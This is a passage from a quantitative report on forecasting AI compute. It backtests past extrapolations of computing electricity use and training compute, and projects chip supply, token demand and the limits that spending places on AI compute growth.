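Both rates describe quarterly sales in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates from each chip's peak 8-bit speed. But Epoch AI's rate of 2.3× a year since 2019 should not go on the same chart, because it describes the running total of Nvidia's chips alone.

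The data used for the 3.3× fit already showed the slowdown. The rates in the table below are calculated from the first and last quarters of each period in those data, so they differ a little from regression estimates. The first three rows exclude designers whose figures begin only in 2024.

| Designers | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Google | First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 5.9× |
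| Nvidia and Google | First quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.8× |
| Nvidia and Google | First quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 3.7× |
| All five | First quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.6× |

Before the surge, Nvidia's sales grew much more slowly, at about 1.4× a year between the second quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023. The 3.3× figure averages a slow year, a boom and a steadier period, so it is a poor guide to later growth. Changes in which designers the data covers can also distort the growth rate. If we compare Nvidia and Google in early 2023 with all five designers in early 2024, apparent growth that year rises from 5.9× to 7.9×.

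I would not treat 2.5× as settled either.

The 2024 breakpoint is justified because the boom ended and the coverage became complete that year. But a short window can start or end at an unusual moment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, though they note that it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The arrival of Nvidia's Rubin chips could push the rate back up. Google's chips could too, since Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces them, doubled its shipments of compute in a single quarter of 2026. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, so a window that covers whole generations is safer than one that ends just before a launch.

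The published error range was little help in foreseeing the change. The 90% range for the 3.3× fit went down only to 2.7×, and the 2.5× rate is below that. Such a range measures how precisely the data fix the slope, assuming that one slope applies throughout and that each quarter's deviation is independent of the last. Neither assumption holds here. Growth changed speed, and neighbouring quarters share errors because Epoch AI spreads sales evenly across the calendar when it has only fiscal-quarter, half-year or annual figures. For example, it estimates exactly 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips for every quarter of 2024.

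### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

Exponential growth can't continue forever, but fitting a logistic curve to data from far below the ceiling is a poor way to estimate that ceiling, because the curve is almost identical to an exponential one there. Its growth rate is r × (1 − y ÷ K), where y is the current value, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when y is tiny compared with K. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate has therefore fallen by only a tenth. For a series like transistor counts, that would mean growth of 1.34× a year instead of 1.38×, a difference easily hidden by scatter in the data.

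The four transistor counts provide little information. A logistic curve with ceiling K becomes a straight line when the logarithm of y ÷ (K − y) is plotted against time, so the same least-squares method gives the best logistic curve for any chosen K.

| Ceiling | Largest shortfall of a chip below the curve | Date of one trillion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 16% | 2029 |
| 2 trillion | 17% | Mid-2030 |
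| 1.2 trillion | 18% | Late 2032 |
| 600 billion | 21% | Never |

All four curves fit the data about equally well. Fitting software would still estimate a best ceiling, but a slightly different count for one chip could change that estimate enormously. The estimate becomes useful only once growth has clearly slowed, usually after the series has passed half its ceiling and the yearly additions have started to shrink. The curve then adds little, because the slowdown already shows that a limit is near.

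Al Amin, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing AI*, ran into this problem when they fitted a logistic curve to GPU memory capacity from 2000 to 2025. Capacity rose from 64 megabytes to 141 gigabytes over that time, but their curve levels off at around 132 gigabytes. They suggest that a "memory wall" phase might begin between 2028 and 2030.

The ceiling is lower than the last point in the data and less than half of Rubin's 288 gigabytes. It also conflicts with the paper's own description of the trend. Al Amin and colleagues call 2020–2025, when capacity rose from 80 to 141 gigabytes, the steepest part of the curve. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, which would put the ceiling between 160 and 282 gigabytes.

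The paper gives no fitted parameters or error ranges, and its abstract and methods describe polynomial regression, which has no ceiling. It also includes guesses from the chatbots Gemini and GPT-4, which reach 1,024 gigabytes by 2030, nearly eight times the logistic figure. The 2028–2030 date is therefore weak evidence of a coming limit. The date also concerns how much data a chip can hold, while the memory wall Wulf and McKee described concerns how fast the chip can read it.

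An estimate of the ceiling K from outside the data is usually better than a fitted one. A forecaster who knows how many memory stacks factories can make, or how much power a region can supply, can set K directly and use the trend only to estimate when growth will approach it.

### How fast the error grows

Forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go, and J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from there. A good or bad year therefore shifts the whole future path, whereas a regression line assumes the series will return to its trend.

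If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error n steps ahead is

σ² × (n + n² ÷ m)

where σ is the typical size of a shock and m is the number of past steps used to estimate the drift. The first term is the build-up of future shocks. The second comes from having the wrong drift, an error that repeats at every step. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point the drift error dominates, and the error grows roughly in proportion to distance.

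Farmer and Lafond tested the approach by making forecasts from past data for 53 technologies and comparing them with what happened. Once they scaled the errors by each technology's volatility and the forecast distance, the errors followed roughly the same distribution across technologies. They also found that shocks tend to persist from year to year, which makes real errors larger than the simple formula implies.

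For the transistor counts, the formula uses the three two-year steps between chips. The logarithms of the counts rise by 0.39, 0.96 and 0.48, an average of 0.61 per step, or a factor of 1.84. The shocks have a standard deviation of 0.30. The range in the table is one standard deviation either side of the central forecast. It should contain the true value a little under 60% of the time, because three steps give only a rough estimate of the volatility.

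| Year | Central forecast (billions) | Range (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 618 | 435–877 |
| 2030 | 1,137 | 654–1,976 |
| 2032 | 2,091 | 996–4,390 |

The top of the range passes one trillion in 2028 and the bottom in 2032, which matches the dates for packages with four dies and with two. This range is far more useful than the single date of spring 2029, but it doesn't account for a possible ceiling, because a random walk with drift never levels off.

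The same arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about the compute forecast. Juniewicz and You's trend is based on less than three years of sales, so a forecast for 2030 already covers a longer period than the data do, and any error in the 2.5× trend matters more than year-to-year variation.

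## How earlier extrapolations turned out

A backtest fits a method only to old data and compares its forecast with what happened. Published forecasts whose target dates have passed are better evidence, because forecasters could not adjust the method after seeing the outcome. Several forecasts of computers' electricity use are now old enough to check, and so is one famous extrapolation of AI training compute. Most were far too high, but the forecasts that power planners relied on before the AI boom were too low.

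### Half the grid for computers

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that it was reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the US electric grid within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used by the Internet* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the long email argument that followed among Mills, the energy-efficiency expert Amory Lovins and others.

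Huber and Mills had no series of past measurements to extend. They estimated current use by assuming, among other things, that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. That gave 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) a year for the internet, about 8% of US electricity. Adding offline computers and the power used to make them brought the total to 13%. They showed no calculation for their forecast that the share would rise from 13% to half. The forecast implies that the share would grow 1.14× a year, which is modest for computing.

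The larger error was in the starting value. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) reviewed the report behind the article line by line for the US Environmental Protection Agency in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*.

| Item | Mills (TWh a year) | Koomey and colleagues (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | Mills gave each one about as much power as a supercomputer |
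| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills counted websites as servers, though one server hosts many sites |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Most exchanges draw 30–50 kilowatts, and Mills assumed 500 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | A PC and its accessories draw at most 200 watts |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | The same, and people were online for fewer hours |

The memo's corrections cut Mills's total about eightfold. The memo did not cover future growth, so Mills could still have been right about 2009. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) reported a full inventory of office, telecoms and network equipment, which accounted for about 3% of US electricity use, including the electricity used to manufacture it. It also noted that national electricity sales had grown by 2.1% a year since 1995, down from 2.6% in the decade before, although internet use had taken off. Koomey accepted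 that it would take several more years of sales data to settle the question.

Later data supported Koomey. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to a study quoted in a presentation on past forecasting errors by NASEO (2026), the state energy officials' association. That figure excludes desktop PCs, but PCs could not have used the additional 48% needed to reach the predicted 50%.

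Huber and Mills knew that chips were becoming more efficient. They quoted an industry forecast that a 90-watt chip with 21 million transistors, running at 400 megahertz, would be replaced in about a decade by a 175-watt chip with 1.4 billion transistors, running at 1,800 megahertz. Transistor count multiplied by clock speed, a crude measure of capacity, rises 300-fold between those chips, while power only about doubles. They asserted that demand would outrun such gains but never compared the growth rates of demand and efficiency.

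Mills was also science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, which published the underlying report. Koomey describes the society as an offshoot of a coal group, the Western Fuels Association. That connection was a good reason to check the forecast's inputs, but the evidence against the forecast comes from measurements of the equipment.

### Internet traffic as a guide to electricity

Andrae and Edler made a more careful attempt. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), they started from data centres' electricity use in 2010, about 1% of the world total, and rolled it forward with one formula:

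electricity this year = electricity last year × (traffic this year ÷ traffic last year) × (1 − yearly efficiency gain)

Traffic here means the data that move within data centres, between them and out to users. Andrae and Edler took its growth from forecasts by Cisco, the network equipment maker, and assumed it would rise from 1,400 exabytes (billion gigabytes) in 2010 to between 80,000 and 156,000 in 2030. They also assumed that efficiency gains would fall to 5% a year from 2022 as Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, slowed. The last column below shows their traffic multiplied by the electricity per gigabyte that their formula gives for 2030.

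| Scenario | Traffic in 2030 (exabytes) | Efficiency gain per year to 2021 | Data-centre electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 80,000 | 15% | About 1,100 TWh |
| Expected | 107,000 | 10% | About 3,000 TWh |
| Worst | 156,000 | 5% | About 8,000 TWh |

In 2015, Andrae and Edler projected that data centres would use between 3% and 13% of the world's electricity in 2030. With networks and consumer devices included, their worst case reached 51%. They thought the worst case might never happen because of its cost, and expected an outcome between their best and expected cases.

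Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that extrapolations from demand overlook simultaneous efficiency gains. Koomey (2020), a co-author, summarises the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances (virtual computers that share physical machines) rose to 6.5 times its starting level, while data center electricity use rose 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh.

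Traffic rose 11-fold over the same eight years. With this actual growth, Andrae and Edler's formula gives about 570 TWh for 2018 under their best-case efficiency gain and about 930 TWh under their expected one. To get the 205 TWh that Masanet and colleagues found, electricity per unit of traffic would have had to fall by 25% a year, rather than the 15% assumed in the best case.

Several efficiency gains compounded. Servers came to use a quarter as much electricity per unit of work, and storage drives almost ten times less per terabyte. Software that runs many virtual computers on one machine cut the number of servers per workload fivefold, so operators needed only 30% more servers to run 6.5 times as many workloads. Companies also moved work from their own server rooms to large cloud sites. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) lists this move, along with better devices and virtual machines,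 as a main cause of the plateau in electricity use. Large sites waste less power on cooling, and across the industry the ratio of a site's total electricity to the electricity its computers use fell by 25%.

Traffic was also a weak stand-in for computing work, since sending a film to a television moves a lot of data but needs little calculation. In *Our new article published today in Joule*, Koomey (2021) says the main lesson of a 2021 article written with Masanet is that traffic growth does not necessarily mean energy growth. Andrae did not accept that the plateau would last. In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, Andrae complains that other researchers overestimate the power savings still to come and assume that past power use can predict the next decade's.

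### When the plateau ended

Masanet and colleagues judged that known efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of computing output. At the 2010–2018 pace, a doubling takes about three years, so their judgment applied only until about 2021.

Some of the savings could also happen only once. A company that replaces ten idle servers with two busy ones cannot make the same saving again on those two, and the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to the electricity its computing equipment uses cannot fall below one. AI data centres are large and modern from the start, so they have little of this waste to remove.

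The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. Use at AI-focused sites rose 50%. The total is more than double the 205 TWh that Masanet and colleagues estimated for 2018, although the two estimates use different methods.

The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Someone who extrapolated that trend alone would have forecast a collapse in electricity use, but newer uses, such as video generation and AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply.

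The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Andrae and Edler's best case, published in 2015, gave the same share. If that happens, they would be roughly right about the share but not the cause, since they modelled growth from internet traffic.

Mills was partly right too. *Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (Mills, 2025), written for a committee of the US House of Representatives, attributes rising demand to efficiency itself, because cheaper computing led people to buy billions of phones and build thousands of data centres. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. The effect is real, but in principle it was no stronger in 2025 than between 2010 and 2018, when electricity use barely changed. Whether electricity use rises depends on how fast demand for computing grows relative to efficiency, and Mills' 1999 forecast got that badly wrong.

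Even the current level of electricity use is uncertain. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reports that data centres use roughly 4.5% of US electricity, or around 190 TWh. Canary Media reports nearly 313 TWh for a single year. At the same growth rate, a forecast that starts from the higher number will be about 1.6 times as high in every later year.

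### The training run that would cost more than the economy

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the largest AI training runs since 2012. Compute per run rose 300,000-fold in about five years, from AlexNet, an image classifier that took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The exponential trend they fitted doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5× a year. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

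The 3.4-month doubling of training compute stopped almost immediately. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had continued, the largest run of mid-2020 would have taken more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

In a 2022 paper also called *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calculated the cost of continuing OpenAI's trend. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, it grows only 1.19× a year, so the cost of the largest training run on that trend rises almost tenfold each year. They found that by 2026 a single run would cost more than US GDP.

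At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $10 million to $25 trillion in six and a half years. If it started at $100 million, it would reach $25 trillion only one year sooner. For comparison, the IEA expects the largest technology companies' total capital spending to reach about $700 billion in 2026.

The measured compute of leading runs has grown very fast, but much more slowly than the 11.5× a year of OpenAI's trend. It grew about 4.3× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 5× a year from AlexNet to Grok 4. If OpenAI's trend had continued, a leading run would have used around 2 × 10^31 FLOP by the time xAI released Grok 4, more than 40,000 times what Grok 4 used.

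Amodei and Hernandez fitted their trend to a short period that began when training was extremely cheap. AlexNet was trained on two gaming graphics cards, while AlphaGo Zero needed a very large number of Google's specialised chips. Researchers can quickly raise spending from thousands of dollars to millions, but each further thousandfold increase is much harder to pay for. AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual endpoint for the trend, because a program that generates its own training games can use almost unlimited compute.

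Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate of compute growth could not last. They also expected growth in deep learning's use of compute to slow soon, which has held up less well. The sharp slowdown had already happened when they wrote, and compute kept growing around 4× a year afterward.

### Planners who expected flat demand

Power planners have also underestimated demand. In a 2016 report, Berkeley Lab projected that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, up from 70 TWh in 2014. The projection was reasonable because demand had levelled off, but the plateau did not last. When Berkeley Lab announced its next report in December 2024, it estimated that the load had tripled over the past decade and would double or triple again by 2028.

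US electricity demand had grown slowly for two decades, so utilities had more reason than most to expect little growth. Demand then grew 2.8% in 2024 and 2% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, with data centres responsible for about half of the 2025 increase. The consultancy Grid Strategies added up planners' forecasts of five-year growth in US peak demand and found that the total rose from 23 gigawatts in 2022 to 128 in 2024. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the power industry's research institute, EPRI, gives a range for data-centre demand in 2030 that is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

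Growth in a small sector's electricity use is hard to see in national demand, even when it is fast. If data centres use 2% of a country's electricity and their use grows 20% a year, they add 0.4% to total demand in a year, which a mild winter can hide. At 4.5% of the total, the same growth rate adds 0.9%, as much as total US demand used to grow in a year.

Ireland shows this most clearly, because its figures come from electricity meters. According to the Central Statistics Office, data centres' share of metered consumption rose from 5% in 2015 to 23% in 2025. In 2016 their consumption grew by 242 gigawatt-hours, while that of all other customers grew by 514. In 2022 it grew by 1,261, while that of all other customers grew by 58.

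The Irish figures also allow a backtest of the curves from the previous section. The table uses least-squares fits to the figures for 2015 to 2019, extended to 2025.

| | Data-centre use in 2025 (gigawatt-hours) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit | 4,390 | 43% too low |
| Exponential fit, 1.19× a year | 7,380 | 4% too low |
| Metered | 7,663 | |

The exponential fit was much more accurate than the other, though its accuracy in 2025 was partly luck. Actual use was 23% above the curve in 2023, but growth then slowed to 10% a year and the curve nearly caught up. A planner who used either fit in 2019 to decide how many power stations to have ready by 2023 would have planned too few.

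Irish data centres' electricity use rose 76% between 2015 and 2018, while data centres' use worldwide was nearly flat. Grid operators have to supply particular places, so a correct global forecast can still be useless to them.

### What the misses have in common

In computing, demand and efficiency both grow quickly. From 2010 to 2018, traffic grew 1.35× a year and traffic per kilowatt-hour grew 1.34×, so electricity use grew by less than 1% a year. A forecast that used the exact traffic but Andrae and Edler's best-case efficiency gain would still have put electricity use 2.8 times too high after eight years. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the two rates separately and vary each. Huber and Mills did not estimate efficiency, and planners who extrapolated total demand did not estimate either rate for data centres.

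More years of data would have helped OpenAI, since the growth rate from 2012 to 2025 is less than half the one Amodei and Hernandez published. The utilities already had twenty years of steady figures, and more would not have helped because their totals combined a large flat part with a small, fast-growing one. Separating the two would have shown the change years earlier, as it does in the Irish data.

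The forecasters could not have found these errors by checking how well a curve fit the data. Checking against information from outside the data series worked better. Koomey and colleagues measured the power use of an office printer and looked up the power rating of a mainframe, and Lohn and Musser multiplied the trend in computing use by the price of computing.

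## Projecting the demand for AI compute

Demand for AI compute is what developers and their customers would buy at today's prices if enough chips were available. Nobody publishes that figure, so forecasters infer it from training runs, token counts and budgets. Training and inference need separate projections because developers decide how large a training run will be, while inference depends on what millions of customers ask for.

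### Compute per training run

Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to training compute in 2024, and the rate depended heavily on which models it counted.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× |
| Models among the ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× |
| The same group after a break around 2018, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2018–2024 | 4.2× |
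| The same, with the two AlphaGo programs | 2018–2024 | 3.3× |
| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× |
| Ten largest language models after a break around mid-2020 | 2020–2024 | 5.0× |

The 9.5× rate is a poor guide to future growth because language models started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds during those years. Epoch AI now estimates growth of about 5× a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×.

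If training compute had grown 4× a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken 1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 5× a year, it would have taken 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2 × 10^25. This test is easier than a real forecast because the data behind those rates include GPT-4. Models from before June 2020 gave a rate of 3.2× or 6.9× a year, depending on the group of models, so a forecaster using those rates in 2020 would have predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25.

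If the current trend continues from Grok 4, the largest training run in mid-2027 will use about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 1.8 × 10^28. An H100 running for 100 days at 40% of its 8-bit speed does about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, so the run would need 1.8 million H100-equivalents to finish in that time. OpenAI had about 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

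Growth may slow before then. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and suggests that this contribution could end around 2027. Developers who train for very long miss out on newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5× a year would fall to 5^(2/3), or 2.9×.

The model trained with the most compute is not always the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, as for post-training, which refines it. New post-training methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less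 than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have brought them to 56 times.

Epoch AI expected this pause to be temporary because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would close a hundredfold gap in eight months, and further growth would then require more total compute again. But there is little evidence on recent models. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

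### From single runs to whole companies

Since final training runs use only part of a developer's compute, growth in its total compute is a better measure of its demand. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute, measured in H100-equivalents, quadrupled each year over this period. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D.

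A forecaster should not apply that 4× to the whole world, because the leading labs can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×, they reach 40% in two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, they can grow little faster than the industry.

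### From tokens to operations and bytes

Forecasts of inference compute start from the number of tokens processed. A model does about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, for every weight it uses. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so a token takes about 64 billion FLOP. A request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens therefore takes 9,000 × 64 billion, or about 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP.

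Each step of decode reads the model's 500 gigabytes of weights once for the whole batch of users, plus each user's stored results, about 35 kilobytes for every token of earlier text. So

bytes read per output token = 500 gigabytes ÷ users in the batch + 35 kilobytes × context length

where context length is the amount of text the model has to take into account. The table applies both calculations to 4 billion output tokens per second, in requests that each produce 1,000 tokens.

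| Input tokens per request | FLOP per request | H100-equivalents needed at rated 8-bit speed | Stored results read per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5.8 × 10^14 | 1.2 million | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 25,000 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 3.3 million | 0.9 gigabytes |
| 128,000 | 8.3 × 10^15 | 16.5 million | 4.5 gigabytes |

Generating the same number of output tokens can take 14 times as many chips when the input is longer, so output tokens alone are a poor basis for estimating demand for chips. At the longest input length, reading stored results would take 18 million terabytes per second, about a quarter of the rated memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022.

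These FLOP figures leave out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. In Epoch AI's example, attention takes less than a third of the arithmetic time for an 8,000-token input. But the time it takes grows with the square of the input's length, so at 128,000 tokens it takes several times as long as the rest of the arithmetic.

Caching reduces the number of chips needed. A coding agent sends mostly the same text at each step, so the provider can reuse earlier results instead of recomputing them. If 80% of a 128,000-token input comes from the cache, the number of chips in the last row falls from 16.5 million to 3.4 million. The number of bytes read during decode stays the same.

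### How many tokens people want

In a May 2026 study, Emberson and Sevilla estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, growing about 10× a year. They compared this with a capacity of 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, depending on context length, which a later section examines. They call their demand proxies imperfect.

Google publishes the longest series of monthly token counts. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, reported 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, or over 1.2 billion per second. The May 2026 count very likely includes input. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, about 130 million tokens per second are output. Google places AI summaries in its search results, and a token from a small search model counts the same as one from its best model.

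Growth in the series has also slowed, from 49× in the first year to 7× in the second. The tokens that outside developers and companies buy directly are probably a better guide to paid demand. They grew even more slowly, from 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, or 4.6× (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Over three years, demand would grow 1,000-fold at 10× a year but only 97-fold at 4.6×.

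Emberson and Sevilla cite the newsletter Exponential View's estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide, or about 5 billion per second. This total also mixes input with output and small models with large ones. With 8 input tokens per output token, it includes about 560 million output tokens per second, and with 25, about 200 million.

The range of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second is based on software engineers' use of AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which implies roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which buys 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Emberson and Sevilla multiplied these daily rates by the number of engineers who used AI daily in mid-2025, about 47% of 30 million worldwide.

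Meta's figure covers all its staff, and Apple's is a spending limit, which its engineers may not reach. Estimates of the number of engineers run from 20 million to 50 million. The upper end of the demand estimate also implies implausibly high spending. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, they would spend over $1 trillion a year, about as much as global AI capital spending in 2026. Four billion tokens per second is therefore what engineers might use if their employers let them spend as much as Apple does, which most employers do not.

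Forecasters should not extrapolate the growth in AI use among small groups of heavy users. Token use by Google's internal developer tools rose from half a trillion a day in March 2026 to over three trillion in May. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the coding-agent spending of OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month, which would be a 4,096-fold rise if it continued for a year. Such users can show how much one person might want to use, but their growth rate is weak evidence about the whole market.

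### Recorded use during a shortage

The token counts above all measure use, which is the smaller of demand and supply. They therefore track demand while chips are plentiful and supply once chips run short. In this example, demand grows 10× a year and supply grows 3.4× a year, both from invented starting values.

| Year | Demand | Supply | Recorded use | Growth in recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
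| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| 2 | 10 | 10.2 | 10 | 10× |
| 3 | 100 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 3.5× |
| 4 | 1,000 | 118 | 118 | 3.4× |

Customers want eight times the compute they are getting, but a forecaster who fits a curve to the last two years concludes that demand has slowed to match supply and so predicts no shortage.

Limited capacity may explain Google's slower growth of 4.6×, which equals Li's estimate of one year's growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. The match could be a coincidence, but it makes the slower growth weak evidence of slower demand.

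Prices help separate the two explanations. If demand had slowed while supply tripled, the cost of renting a GPU should have fallen, but Epoch AI reports that it rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic was also rationing its subscribers' usage, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. This evidence suggests that use in 2026 understates demand, but the size of the gap is unclear because a modest excess of demand can raise prices sharply when supply can't grow quickly.

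### Orders that count the same demand twice

Orders for chips and data centres, by contrast, overstate demand. A company that needs one gigawatt but doubts that any supplier will deliver on time might reserve a gigawatt with each of three cloud companies, intending to cancel two. If all three order chips to serve it, the chipmaker sees three gigawatts of demand.

Duplicate orders distort growth rates most when the share of duplicates changes. Suppose real demand goes from 100 to 250 to 625 over three years, and customers order everything twice in the middle year only. Orders are then 100, 500 and 625, so they grow 5× and then 1.25×, while demand grows 2.5× each year. Orders therefore overstate growth in the second year and understate it in the third, and they understate it further if customers cancel the duplicates in the third year.

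Forss (2026) argues in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment. Adding up announcements can also count the same chips twice, even when no one has ordered twice. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but it rents nearly all its hardware, so much of that money pays for chips already included in the cloud companies' capital spending. Counting the chips that operators have installed and switched on is safer, but supply limits that count, so it may understate demand.

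### Cheaper tokens and the demand they create

Token counts and compute can grow at very different rates, because the compute behind each token changes:

growth in compute demand = growth in tokens × growth in compute per token

If the number of tokens processed grows 10× a year while smaller models and better software cut compute per token to a third each year, demand for compute grows 3.3× a year. If they cut it to a fifth, demand grows only 2×. Efficiency has improved very fast. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

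People also buy more tokens when the price falls. If the price falls to a tenth, customers who buy ten times as many tokens spend the same as before, and customers who buy 20 times as many spend twice as much. Pichai said in May 2026 that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year, so those companies would probably buy more if prices fell. Axios reports that usage is rising faster than compute costs are falling, so total spending keeps climbing.

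The 10× estimate already includes much of the response to falling prices, since it counts tokens people used while prices were falling. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a quarter to a sixth of GPT-4's price. A forecaster who adds a boost for future price cuts to the 10× trend counts the same response twice. Emberson and Sevilla think demand would also outgrow supply at a fixed model size and price, but none of their proxies holds either one fixed. Their 10× is better read as growth in tokens of all kinds, with the change in compute per token estimated separately.

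### Money as the ceiling

Demand can't exceed what buyers can pay for. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and compute per dollar improved about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Multiplying these growth factors (1.7 × 1.49) gives about 2.5, the recent growth factor of chip sales.

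The time until spending reaches a given share of world output is

years = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(g ÷ (p × w))

where g is the growth factor of compute, p that of compute per dollar and w that of world output. The table assumes a present share of 0.9% and world output growing 5% a year in money terms. It uses both the recent 1.49× for compute per dollar and Epoch AI's longer-run figure of about 1.3×.

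| Growth in compute | Growth in compute per dollar | Growth in spending | Years to 2% of world output | Years to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.49× | 1.7× | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 2.5× | 1.3× | 1.9× | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 4× | 1.49× | 2.7× | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 4× | 1.3× | 3.1× | 0.7 | 1.6 |

If compute grows 2.5× a year from the end of 2026, spending will reach 5% of world output, over $6 trillion a year, between late 2029 and late 2030. If compute grows 4× a year, spending will reach that level in 2028. Epoch AI thinks growth of that kind would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. The growth rate of compute affects the date much more than the choice of ceiling does. At 4× a year, raising the ceiling from 5% to 10% delays the date by only about eight months.

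Fleets for research and inference will strain budgets sooner than any single training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Grok 4 cost around $500 million, so a run on that trend would cost $10 billion near the end of 2028.

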